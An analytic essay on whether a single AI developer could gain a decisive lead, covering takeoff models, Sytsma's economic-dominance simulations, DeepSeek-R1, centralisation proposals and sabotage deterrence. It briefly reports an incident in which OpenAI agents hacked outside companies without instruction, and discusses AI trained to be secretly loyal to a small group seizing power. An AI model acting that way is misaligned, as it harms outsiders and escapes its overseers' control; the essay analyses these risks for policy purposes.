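Hanson agreed that AI could make the economy grow enormously faster, but he doubted that one project would keep the gains. Progress normally comes from many contributors who sell and trade their discoveries and copy one another. Econlib published a short endorsement of his side, which expects any superintelligence to arrive gradually and in many places, without a dramatic advantage for whoever is first.

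One of Hanson's test cases was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart's laboratory built computer tools partly to help it build better ones, so its progress could have compounded. The tools were excellent and other people adopted them, but the laboratory did not come to dominate the computer industry. Yudkowsky replied that the tools had sped up typing and sharing documents but not thinking, which the staff still did with human brains, and that an AI that improved its own thinking would remove that limit.

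So far the race has looked more like Hanson's account. Several companies have stayed close together by borrowing each other's methods, and they have needed thousands of customers and suppliers to pay for their work. But Yudkowsky was describing what happens once AI does most of the research, which it doesn't yet do. He can also point out that one general training method produced a wide range of skills, whereas Hanson had expected ability to depend more on slowly accumulating separate pieces of knowledge.

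### How lead time and takeoff speed interact

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reduced much of this dispute to how the leader's head start compares with the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

If the takeoff lasts days and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If it lasts thirty years, a six-month lead hardly matters and several projects go through it together. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting months or a few years could end with one project dominant or with several still competing. In past technology races, the runner-up has also been months or a few years behind. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union.

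What determines the speed? Bostrom wrote the rate of improvement as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R},$$

where $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is the quality-adjusted effort going into improving it, and $R$ is how hard it is to improve. Suppose the system does all the research on itself, so that $O$ rises in proportion to $I$. If $R$ stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If each advance makes the next one proportionally harder, $R$ rises along with $I$, the two cancel, and intelligence grows only at a steady rate. Self-improvement therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion.

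It doesn't guarantee a widening lead either. Suppose two projects follow the same exponential curve, one of them $L$ months behind. If ability doubles every $T$ months, the leader is always

$$2^{L/T}$$

times as capable as the follower. With a six-month lead and ability doubling once a year, that is about 1.4 times. If ability doubles every month, it is 64 times. The ratio changes when the pace changes, but at any constant pace it stays where it is.

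Bostrom also argued that an AI would be better than a human organisation at exploiting a lead, because its parts would all share one goal and wouldn't defect to a competitor. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) objects that rivals only need enough ability to resist the leader, not to match it, and that this usually takes less time to acquire than the ability to dominate. That seems right for countries with nuclear weapons, but less so for a start-up.

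### Kokotajlo's argument and his retraction

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a slow takeoff could still end in domination, although Bostrom's view might suggest otherwise. He supposed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave a more than 30% chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

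His argument has three steps:

1. During the past 300 years, the strongest country could several times have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier. For instance, he thought that the steamships of 1860 made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and about 4 months is worth as much as 30 years was then.
3. A company could build up such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret while still using everyone else's published ones.

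The leading company would only need more secret discoveries than any single rival, not more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying. Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery secret, but keeping secrets is much harder for an entire economy than for one company. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

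The historical comparison is loose, and Kokotajlo said he was no historian. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained a more serious mistake he had found in the third step, where he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose the field produces 100 important ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

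Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas came from public research, it would be as if a wind blowing on both cars provided nine-tenths of the acceleration. The distance would still grow slightly, but the gap in seconds would become much smaller.

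He concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that keeping a three-year lead throughout a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century. He kept the first two steps, and added that a corporation doing 30% of the relevant research at the start could probably still get far enough ahead. That makes the leader's share of progress more important than the size of its initial lead. A company six months ahead that depends on everyone else's papers is in a weaker position than one three months ahead that makes most of its own discoveries.

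### Is there a decisive step?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions an assumption often made in talk of "winning", that reaching some level of AI gives an actor control over everyone who hasn't reached it. An actor at capability level 30 might well dominate one at level 15, but it doesn't follow that any single step, such as from 29 to 30, gives control over a rival one level below. If AI improves fairly continuously, dominance requires a lead of many levels, and the first actor to build AGI may be only one level ahead.

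They give several reasons why a long lead is hard to get. More data and computing power may bring diminishing returns, so the leader pays more for each step than its followers. Followers can learn from the leader's products. States can steal models, since AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and only level 5 would stop the best-resourced attackers. States might also resort to sabotage.

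Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that countries can quickly turn general-purpose technologies into military dominance. A country with a better AI model would still need factories to make drones and other weapons in large numbers, and building those factories takes time.

The weak point in this case is the assumption that the steps stay the same size. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an AI able to find more efficient training methods might produce a successor that finds still better ones, which could let a leader climb many levels while its rivals climbed one. They reasonably treat this as an open question, so the ladder describes what happens if Yudkowsky is wrong but doesn't refute him.

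### RAND's model of economic dominance

A leader could also pull away economically, without any sudden jump in ability. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, offers the most detailed model of how. Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, follows two rival blocs and tracks three gaps between them:

- $x$, the technology gap, or how much better the leader's AI is
- $z$, the deployment gap, or how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy
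- $h$, the hardware gap, or how many more chips and data centres it has to run AI on

All the gaps are logarithms of ratios. A gap of 0 means the blocs are level, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 1.4 means about four times. Doubling the gap therefore squares the ratio.

Once the initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

$$\dot x = \lambda_x x + \beta\,\min(z,h)$$

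$$\dot z = \rho x + \lambda_z z - \tau\,\max(z-h,\,0)$$

$$\dot h = \lambda_h h + \mu y$$

The dot means the rate of change per year, and $y$ is the gap in income per person. If investment responds quickly, $y$ equals $x+z$, or $x+h$ when hardware limits how much AI the leader can run.

| Symbol | What it measures | Range Sytsma tried |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_x$ | How fast the technology gap shrinks (if negative) or feeds itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
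| $\lambda_z$ | How fast the deployment gap shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| $\lambda_h$ | How fast the hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| $\beta$ | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| $\rho$ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| $\tau$ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| $\mu$ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

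A positive $\lambda_x$ represents recursive self-improvement, where a better AI makes the technology gap grow faster. If $\lambda_x$ is negative, rivals copy the technology and the gap closes unless something else keeps it open.

### When a lead feeds itself

Even if hardware is plentiful and the technology gap would otherwise shrink, the leader can pull away through what Sytsma calls a development flywheel. Greater use of its AI generates data and experience that improve the AI, which leads to more use.

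To see when this works, imagine that the deployment gap stays at $z$ for a while. The technology gap then settles where learning balances copying, at $\beta z/|\lambda_x|$. A technology gap of that size can support a deployment gap $\rho/|\lambda_z|$ times as large. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies the original gap by

$$\frac{\beta\rho}{\lambda_x\lambda_z}.$$

The gap grows if this is more than 1, which means $\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$, and fades if it is less than 1. This is much like Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, but the feedback loop runs through customers and doesn't require an AI that redesigns itself.

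When hardware is scarce, extra customers don't help the leader because it can't serve them. The loop has to run through money instead. Better technology raises income, some of the income buys hardware, and the hardware lets the leader run more AI and learn from it. The lead then compounds if

$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu).$$

The $\mu$ on the right is there because hardware also raises income directly, which slows the decay of the hardware gap.

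Sytsma illustrates the model with several sets of assumptions. In the "development flywheel" case, all three gaps shrink fairly quickly by themselves, but $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.9. In the "scaling wall" case, the gaps shrink even faster and the feedback is weak. In the "stable gap" case, the gaps shrink more slowly than in the other two, and the feedback strength is in between. The table applies both conditions to each case.

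| Case | If hardware is plentiful | If hardware is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04: lead grows | 0.09 against 0.02: lead grows |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225: lead grows | 0.010 against 0.015: lead shrinks |
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625: lead shrinks | 0.0005 against 0.06: lead shrinks |

Sytsma treats the stable gap as a case of scarce hardware, in which the leader doesn't keep pulling further ahead. But solving the equations for this case shows that the gap eventually takes about 32 years to halve, so a follower could still be well behind a generation later. Only the shortage keeps the gap from growing, since with plentiful hardware it would double about every five years.

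A chip shortage also slows the flywheel. The gap between the leader and its rivals doubles about once a year when hardware is plentiful and every four and a half years when it is scarce. But if the leader can buy enough chips to escape the shortage before its rivals do, the shortage protects its lead.

### What the simulations show

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges above and ran the model 4,000 times. The runs differed in how quickly investment responded to higher productivity and in how long the leader's head start lasted before fading (3, 6, 12 or 24 months). The table shows the percentage of runs with each result after 20 years.

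| Head start | Investment | Lead dies out | Lead grows, but income gap below 100 times | Income gap reaches 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
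| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

The lead dies out in about a fifth of runs, almost regardless of the length of the head start, which mostly affects how far apart the blocs get. For a hundredfold gap to open in 20 years, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. In the middle group, the leader's income is on average only about 30% higher after 20 years.

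The result in the last column depends heavily on how often Sytsma assumed recursive self-improvement, so it does not mean that economic dominance has a roughly even chance of happening. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive $\lambda_x$. Another 80 reached it mainly by reinvesting in hardware, and two through the flywheel.

Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of all runs assumed that a technology lead reinforces itself. About 78% of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, only about 5% ended that way, and more than half converged. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of self-reinforcing progress, and otherwise accepts Sytsma's ranges, should put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13%, rather than the 50% found across all runs.

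The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. Sytsma started from estimates that improvements in AI software have the same effect as doubling computing power every six months, which raises its natural logarithm by about 1.4 a year. Automated research might make this progress four times as fast, an increase of 3 × 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumed that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after others copy it. This gives $0.25 \times 0.5 \times 3 \times 1.4 \approx 0.53$.

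But 0.53 is how much the gap would grow each year if only the leader had automated research, whereas the equations multiply $\lambda_x$ by the gap. The two agree only when the gap is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good. With $\lambda_x$ set to 0.53, the equations give slower growth than the estimate implies for a smaller lead, and faster growth for a larger one. The estimate therefore doesn't show that a lead would grow faster as it gets larger, which is the effect that produces most of the hundredfold gaps.

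### What the follower can do

Sytsma also tested policies the follower could use against the leader once the leader's income was five times its own. In one, "full-stack denial", the follower tries to slow the leader's research and restrict its access to hardware. The strong version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12% of those with it. Limiting where the leader could sell its AI was much less effective, preventing the gap in 19% and 1% of runs respectively.

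Acting early helped the follower because the gap was still small, and the follower would usually have some time to act. In a summary also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it, though some runs took only three years.

The model behind these results leaves out a lot that would matter in practice. It has only two blocs, neither with allies. AI can replace human labour perfectly and always does what its owners want. The rates stay constant for 20 years, although Sytsma notes that if rivals tried harder as they fell further behind, the gap could be large but limited instead of growing endlessly. The results concern income, which doesn't automatically bring military or political control.

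The model also can't represent one side overtaking the other, because the leader's advantage in its equations can shrink towards zero but never change sign. This makes it a poor guide to the contest between companies, though it fits countries better. Since GPT-4 came out in 2023, first place on Epoch AI's index has moved repeatedly between American companies but has never left the United States.

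### How followers catch up

Sytsma's model uses a single number for the rate at which rivals close a technology gap. In reality, rivals can close it in at least four ways: by reading what the leaders publish, hiring their staff, training on their models' output, or stealing from them.

Published research was once the easiest way for rivals to learn a leader's methods. OpenAI, for example, built its GPT models on the transformer, which Google had published. Now that the leading companies publish less, hiring matters more. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million to people at OpenAI. Meta's hiring helped it build a model that was close behind the leading ones by spring 2026.

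In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one to reproduce the answers. The weaker model learns from worked solutions, so it doesn't have to find them all by trial and error. The leader can ban this in its terms of use and block suspicious accounts, but it can't easily sell answers to the public while keeping them from competitors.

Theft is less common, or at least less often discovered. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A thief who got a model's parameters would save even more work, but would still need the hardware and skill to run and improve the model.

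### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known case of catching up is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Four months earlier, OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning model, o1-preview, which was much better at mathematics and programming than earlier models. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training now common among the leading companies, but it kept the details secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

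DeepSeek found a fairly simple method that worked. It gave its existing language model, V3, mathematics and programming problems and rewarded correct answers. An experimental version, R1-Zero, got no worked examples of reasoning at this stage. Its score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and its answers grew longer as it learned to check its work.

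R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore started R1's training with a few thousand readable examples and added more training at the end. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December. R1 scored lower than o1 on graduate-level science questions, with 71.5% against 75.7%.

DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's major advance within months, even though the United States restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. This was partly because OpenAI had already shown that the approach would work. A company deciding in September 2024 whether to spend months on reinforcement learning could rely on that result, which OpenAI did not have when it started.

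DeepSeek then published its method and the model's parameters, making it easier for others to catch up. It also tested distillation by training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on R1's answers. The smaller model scored 72.6% on AIME, while applying reinforcement learning directly to a model of that size gave only 47.0%. For a small developer, distillation was both cheaper and more effective than repeating the reinforcement learning.

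OpenAI and DeepSeek disagree about whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models in the same way. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of distillation. DeepSeek later said that it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages used to train V3 could have included text written by those models. If OpenAI was right, the case shows that a leader has trouble selling a model without letting rivals copy some of its abilities. Otherwise, it shows that hiding the method kept OpenAI ahead for only a few months.

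DeepSeek's costs were low, but people often exaggerated how low. The $5.6 million that made headlines covered the final training run of V3, priced as if DeepSeek had rented the chips. It left out staff, earlier experiments and the cost of buying hardware.

R1 also didn't put DeepSeek in the lead. DeepSeek had caught up with where OpenAI had been, as followers usually do, and eleven days later OpenAI released o3-mini, which scored 87.3% on AIME at its highest setting. DeepSeek was still some way behind the best models in 2026, when open models trailed by about four months on average.

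Sytsma adds that catching up in technology doesn't close the other gaps. R1 created more demand than DeepSeek's servers could meet, so in February 2025 the company stopped selling new credit to developers for several weeks. A rival with more data centres could have served those customers, earned revenue from them and learned from how they used the model. This is the hardware loop in Sytsma's equations, but a few weeks of shortage at one company is very little evidence that the loop is strong enough to produce dominance.

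### The trouble with keeping a lead secret

A leader could prevent distillation by not releasing its best model. Kokotajlo expected leading companies to "go quiet" in this way, and some have already held back models or limited who can use them. But a model used only inside the company doesn't bring in the revenue and customer data that drive the economic loops.

The two main routes to dominance therefore conflict. A company that sells its best AI earns money for hardware but helps its rivals copy the technology. Keeping the AI private protects the technology, but the company then has to find the money elsewhere. The best compromise is probably to sell last year's model and use the new one internally, though this gives customers less reason to choose the company over a rival that sells something newer.

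Keeping a model secret makes more sense if the model is very good at AI research. The company could then benefit from the model without selling it, and fund itself with investors' money for a while. Evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research therefore matters more to the question of dominance than evidence on market share.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI has begun to improve AI. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, software tests them, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This is recursive self-improvement in a literal sense, since Gemini models were helping to train their successors. But the calculation was a small part of training, so the total training time fell by only 1%.

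Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of it Claude had led. Even if those models overstated Claude's share, the rise was very fast. But Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

The two findings are easy to reconcile. If AI takes over a share $p$ of the work and does it $s$ times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

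$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

With $p$ at 26%, the total speed-up could be at most about 1.35, even if Claude did its share instantly. The pace would double only if half the work took no time, and rise tenfold only if nine-tenths did. This is a rough guide, since researchers also use AI in the work they lead, and leading a quarter of the work may not save a quarter of the time. Experiments also need chips, so a laboratory that already has more good ideas than it can test gains little from having more.

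The formula also shows why slow acceleration so far is only limited reassurance. Raising Claude's share of the work from 0% to 50% at best doubles the pace, and so does raising it from 90% to 95%. If Claude's share keeps rising, most of the speed-up will come as it approaches 100%.

Impressions from inside a company are a poor way to detect such a change. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with them. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the 19% is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to want outside checks on what companies report about their own acceleration.

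Even a large acceleration would help the leader keep its lead only if it were larger than the acceleration at rival companies. Anthropic sells versions of the same models to anyone who wants to write software, including people who build AI. Google has AlphaEvolve, and OpenAI is automating its research too. If all three double their speed at about the same time, none of them gains on the others. A two-month lead would then represent as much progress as a four-month lead does today, if the follower still took two months to catch up.

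## Would a single central project make the outcome easier to predict?

Merging the leading AI projects would make the winning developer easier to predict, but mostly because there would be fewer candidates. American models have held first place on Epoch AI's index since GPT-4 came out in 2023, so a forecaster can already predict with some confidence that an American developer will lead. If the American companies merged, the same forecast would apply to a single organisation, although nobody would have learned anything new. The winning architecture would be no easier to predict, and rivals' reactions could make the rest of the race harder to predict.

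### Who wants to centralise AI?

The boldest national proposal is named after the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to reach AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) opposes the idea but describes how it might work. The government would use emergency production powers to send AI chips to a desert compound, where top researchers would try to build superintelligence before China could.

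The United States had not publicly set up such a project by early December 2026. The closest was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 with an order that compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. According to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, it brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and national laboratories to work on scientific problems. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion of computing to it. These developers still build their own competing models.

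Others would prefer an international laboratory like CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva that European governments fund together. Il Riformista's *CERN per l'IA* names supporters of a European version, including the Nobel prize-winning physicist Giorgio Parisi, the International Center for Future Generations and Italy's Democratic Party. The party estimates that it would cost between €700 million and €1 billion a year at first.

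Part of a central project now exists. On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, Poland, the Netherlands, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that private partners have promised €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The governments are considering adding 100 million hours a year on graphics chips, enough to keep about 11,400 chips running all year. If those chips were H100s, they would provide about 4% of the capacity of Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle.

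But the European laboratory doesn't centralise anything outside Europe, where the American and Chinese companies will carry on as before. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027. It also plans to study models of the physical world and new ways of learning, so it could make AI development more varied. Only an exclusive laboratory would settle who the developer is. The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), proposed in 2023, would have been exclusive, with advanced AI development banned everywhere else, but no government has adopted the proposal.

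A merger of Western projects would be less ambitious than MAGIC but still combine most of today's leading developers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted something similar in *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay series that includes *The Free World Must Prevail*. He expected the American government to be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the companies' researchers working in a secure location and allied democracies taking part. In November 2026 the companies were still releasing rival flagship models within days of one another.

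### One Western project or several?

The most careful comparison is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought calls it a rough note and stresses that it is unsure of its conclusions. The note is mainly about racing, the concentration of power, and the security of models and secrets.

A merger would end most of the racing between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Forethought doubts this would help as much as it seems to, because regulation could also slow the companies down and competition has some good effects. Rivals look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

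A single project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling all the West's chips would speed up the American project, and a longer lead would give it time to pause when AI became dangerous. However, a large government project might be slow and bureaucratic. China might respond by centralising its own development, or try to hold the Americans back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Leaders would also find it politically difficult to pause a project they had justified as a way to beat China.

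Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Competing companies sell their best models because customers would otherwise go elsewhere, but a single project could keep its best AI for itself. Fewer outside experts would be able to spot wrongdoing, and the project would work closely with the government. In the worst case, a small group could train AI systems to be secretly loyal to it and use them to seize power. The project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, but that rule would be easier to abandon than competition between companies.

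A merged project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, but it would also be a more attractive target. Forethought therefore thinks a merger would do more to keep models away from small groups than from China, which has the most skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising AI development would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. It also says that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

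### The case for merging

The best argument for merging AI projects is that competing companies may lose control of a dangerous system. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, below 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is 40% might reasonably accept a greater concentration of power if merging left more time for safety work.

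A single central project would provide extra time only if regulation were too weak to restrain several competing companies and China lacked the chips to speed up in response to a merger. Forethought doubts these conditions would hold but doesn't rule them out. Security also matters, because a lead is of little use if several companies can't protect their models as well as one project could.

Events since 2024 support the doubts about regulation. In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked outside companies without anyone telling them to. The main American response, two months later, was an accord that the Associated Press described as voluntary. This is a point in favour of merging, but a central project hurrying to beat China could have had the same accident, with fewer outsiders able to notice it.

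Some people also argue that centralisation is inevitable, so governments should start designing a good version now. They say this partly because training may become too expensive for more than one project. Forethought replies that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit.

The leader may pull too far ahead for anyone to catch. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one, which would limit how far behind they could fall. Effective compute measures both the amount of calculation and the efficiency of the algorithms. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow tenfold in about 17 months. Effective compute would grow tenfold sooner, because algorithms are improving too.

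If Forethought is right that governments can still choose whether to centralise AI development, the number of serious contenders depends partly on policy, so a forecaster who looked only at costs and chips could badly misjudge that number.

### Why naming the developer does not name the design

If the United States had merged all its AI laboratories in 2016, everyone would have known who the American developer was, but not that the transformer was coming the following year. A central project can announce its architecture in advance, as Japan's Fifth Generation project did, but this helps a forecaster only if the project chooses a good one.

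One way to reduce the risk is to try several designs. In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson, then at RAND, explained that this makes sense early in a project, when nobody knows which approach is best and testing one costs much less than building the final product. Starting several and dropping the weaker ones as evidence comes in can then be cheaper than choosing one on paper and discovering later that it was the wrong choice.

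If each of $n$ approaches has a chance $p$ of working, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Five approaches with a 20% chance each therefore give a 67% chance of success. Each one adds less than the one before. The first adds 20 percentage points and the fifth about 8, so if success were worth $100 billion, the fifth would be worth about $8 billion.

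Even when the project is likely to succeed, the winning approach can be hard to predict. With the same numbers, if the five approaches are equally promising, each has only about a 13% chance of being the one the project ends up using.

The 67% also depends on the approaches being independent. Suppose they all rely on one assumption, such as that more computing power will keep improving neural networks. Let $q$ be the chance that the assumption is true, and suppose none of the approaches works if it is false. If each approach still has an overall chance $p$, the chance that at least one works falls to

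$$q\left[1-\left(1-\frac{p}{q}\right)^n\right].$$

| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Chance that at least one of five approaches works |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 20% | 20% |

In the last row, the approaches all succeed or fail together, so paying for five is no better than paying for one.

Competition between companies doesn't guarantee independent approaches either, since today's leaders all seem to build transformers. The director of a central project could fund more unusual ideas than any of those companies would risk. But if the director chose badly, nobody else in the West would be working on the alternative. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme had this problem when its general-purpose expert system failed and it had no other to replace it.

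### How the Manhattan Project hedged

In May 1942 the scientists planning the American bomb had five ways to make material for it. Three separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, from ordinary uranium. Engineers could spin uranium gas in centrifuges, force it through porous barriers, or bend beams of uranium atoms with magnets. The other two turned uranium into plutonium inside a reactor, one using graphite to slow the neutrons and the other using heavy water. The scientists couldn't tell which method was best, so they recommended continuing with all five.

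The project dropped the centrifuge that November, kept heavy water as a fallback, and built huge plants for the other three methods. When the barrier plant fell behind schedule, the project added a sixth method in 1944, a process the navy had been developing that used heat to separate the uranium. The uranium plants then worked in sequence, starting with the heat plant, which enriched the uranium slightly. The Hiroshima bomb used this uranium, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium from graphite reactors.

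Someone who knew in 1942 that the United States would build the first bomb would therefore have had little chance of predicting how it would enrich the uranium. The long-run outcome was even more surprising, because centrifuges are now the usual way to enrich uranium.

The comparison with AI has limits. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy off course. One important difference here is that physicists in 1942 had a fairly clear idea of the material they needed, whereas there is no agreed recipe for AGI. The methods for making bomb material were also physically very different, so one could fail while the others worked. Five teams training neural networks on similar chips would be much less independent.

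Secrecy would make forecasting harder too. A secret project would publish no prices or benchmark results, so outsiders would have to rely on indirect clues. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that a bomb project was probably under way. He was right, but he couldn't tell from the missing articles how far the project had got.

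### What rivals might do

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect other countries to sabotage any project that seems close to controlling the world. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

If China learned that an American project was close to superintelligence, it would have a reason to stop the project whether or not the Americans could control it. If they lost control, everyone would be in danger, including China, and if they kept control, they might be able to dominate China. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

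China could start with spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the computers and their power supply, and eventually bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think a central project would be hard to protect. Satellites could detect it, and building its data centres underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They expect the threat of sabotage to discourage countries from attempting one, which would delay superintelligence. To keep this standoff stable, they recommend inspections, a clear order of escalation, and data centres far from cities.

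The main criticism is that the threat might not work. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi points out that each country has to believe that a rival takes superintelligence seriously, that another state would attack any attempt to build it, and that the attack would either succeed or lead to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly guessed that nobody would go far enough to stop it. A country on the verge of superintelligence would be much harder to recognise than one building a bomb, so rivals might hesitate until it was too late. Sabotage might also delay a project by only a few months, and AI systems that check their own work could make sabotage even harder.

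This seems right as an objection to relying on MAIM. But sabotage doesn't have to be a reliable deterrent to make the race harder to forecast. Suppose a central American project has an 80% chance of finishing first if nobody interferes. Let $a$ be the chance of a serious attack, and suppose half of all attacks cost the project its lead. Its overall chance of finishing first is then

$$0.8\,(1-0.5a).$$

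In this invented example, the project's chance of finishing first falls from 76% to 44% as the chance of an attack rises from 10% to 90%. An expert on AI could therefore still get the forecast wrong by misjudging what China's leaders would do. Several competing companies would face the same threat, but an attack on one of them would leave the others running.

The American response is hard to predict as well. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised an imaginary president. They first learned that China was spending $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have built AGI and asked for government support. Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a big advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if it bypassed the government's usual procedures. Those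 who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. All of them had the same information, so American policy could depend largely on who advises the president.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a plan that doesn't depend on predicting who will win the race. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whoever is ahead. These measures would also reduce what a rival could gain from an attack.

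### RAND's eight futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 experts and wrote eight scenarios for *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report on how much depends on the number of developers. Four scenarios have several developers in a close race, and four have one developer far ahead.

| Result | Several developers | One developer |
|---|---|---|
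| The United States gains power | A group of democracies leads | The United States leads alone |
| Its adversaries gain power | A second cold war | China dominates |
| Both lose power | AGI spreads to companies, criminals and others | An "AGI coup" |
| AGI development stops | A treaty after a serious accident | War |

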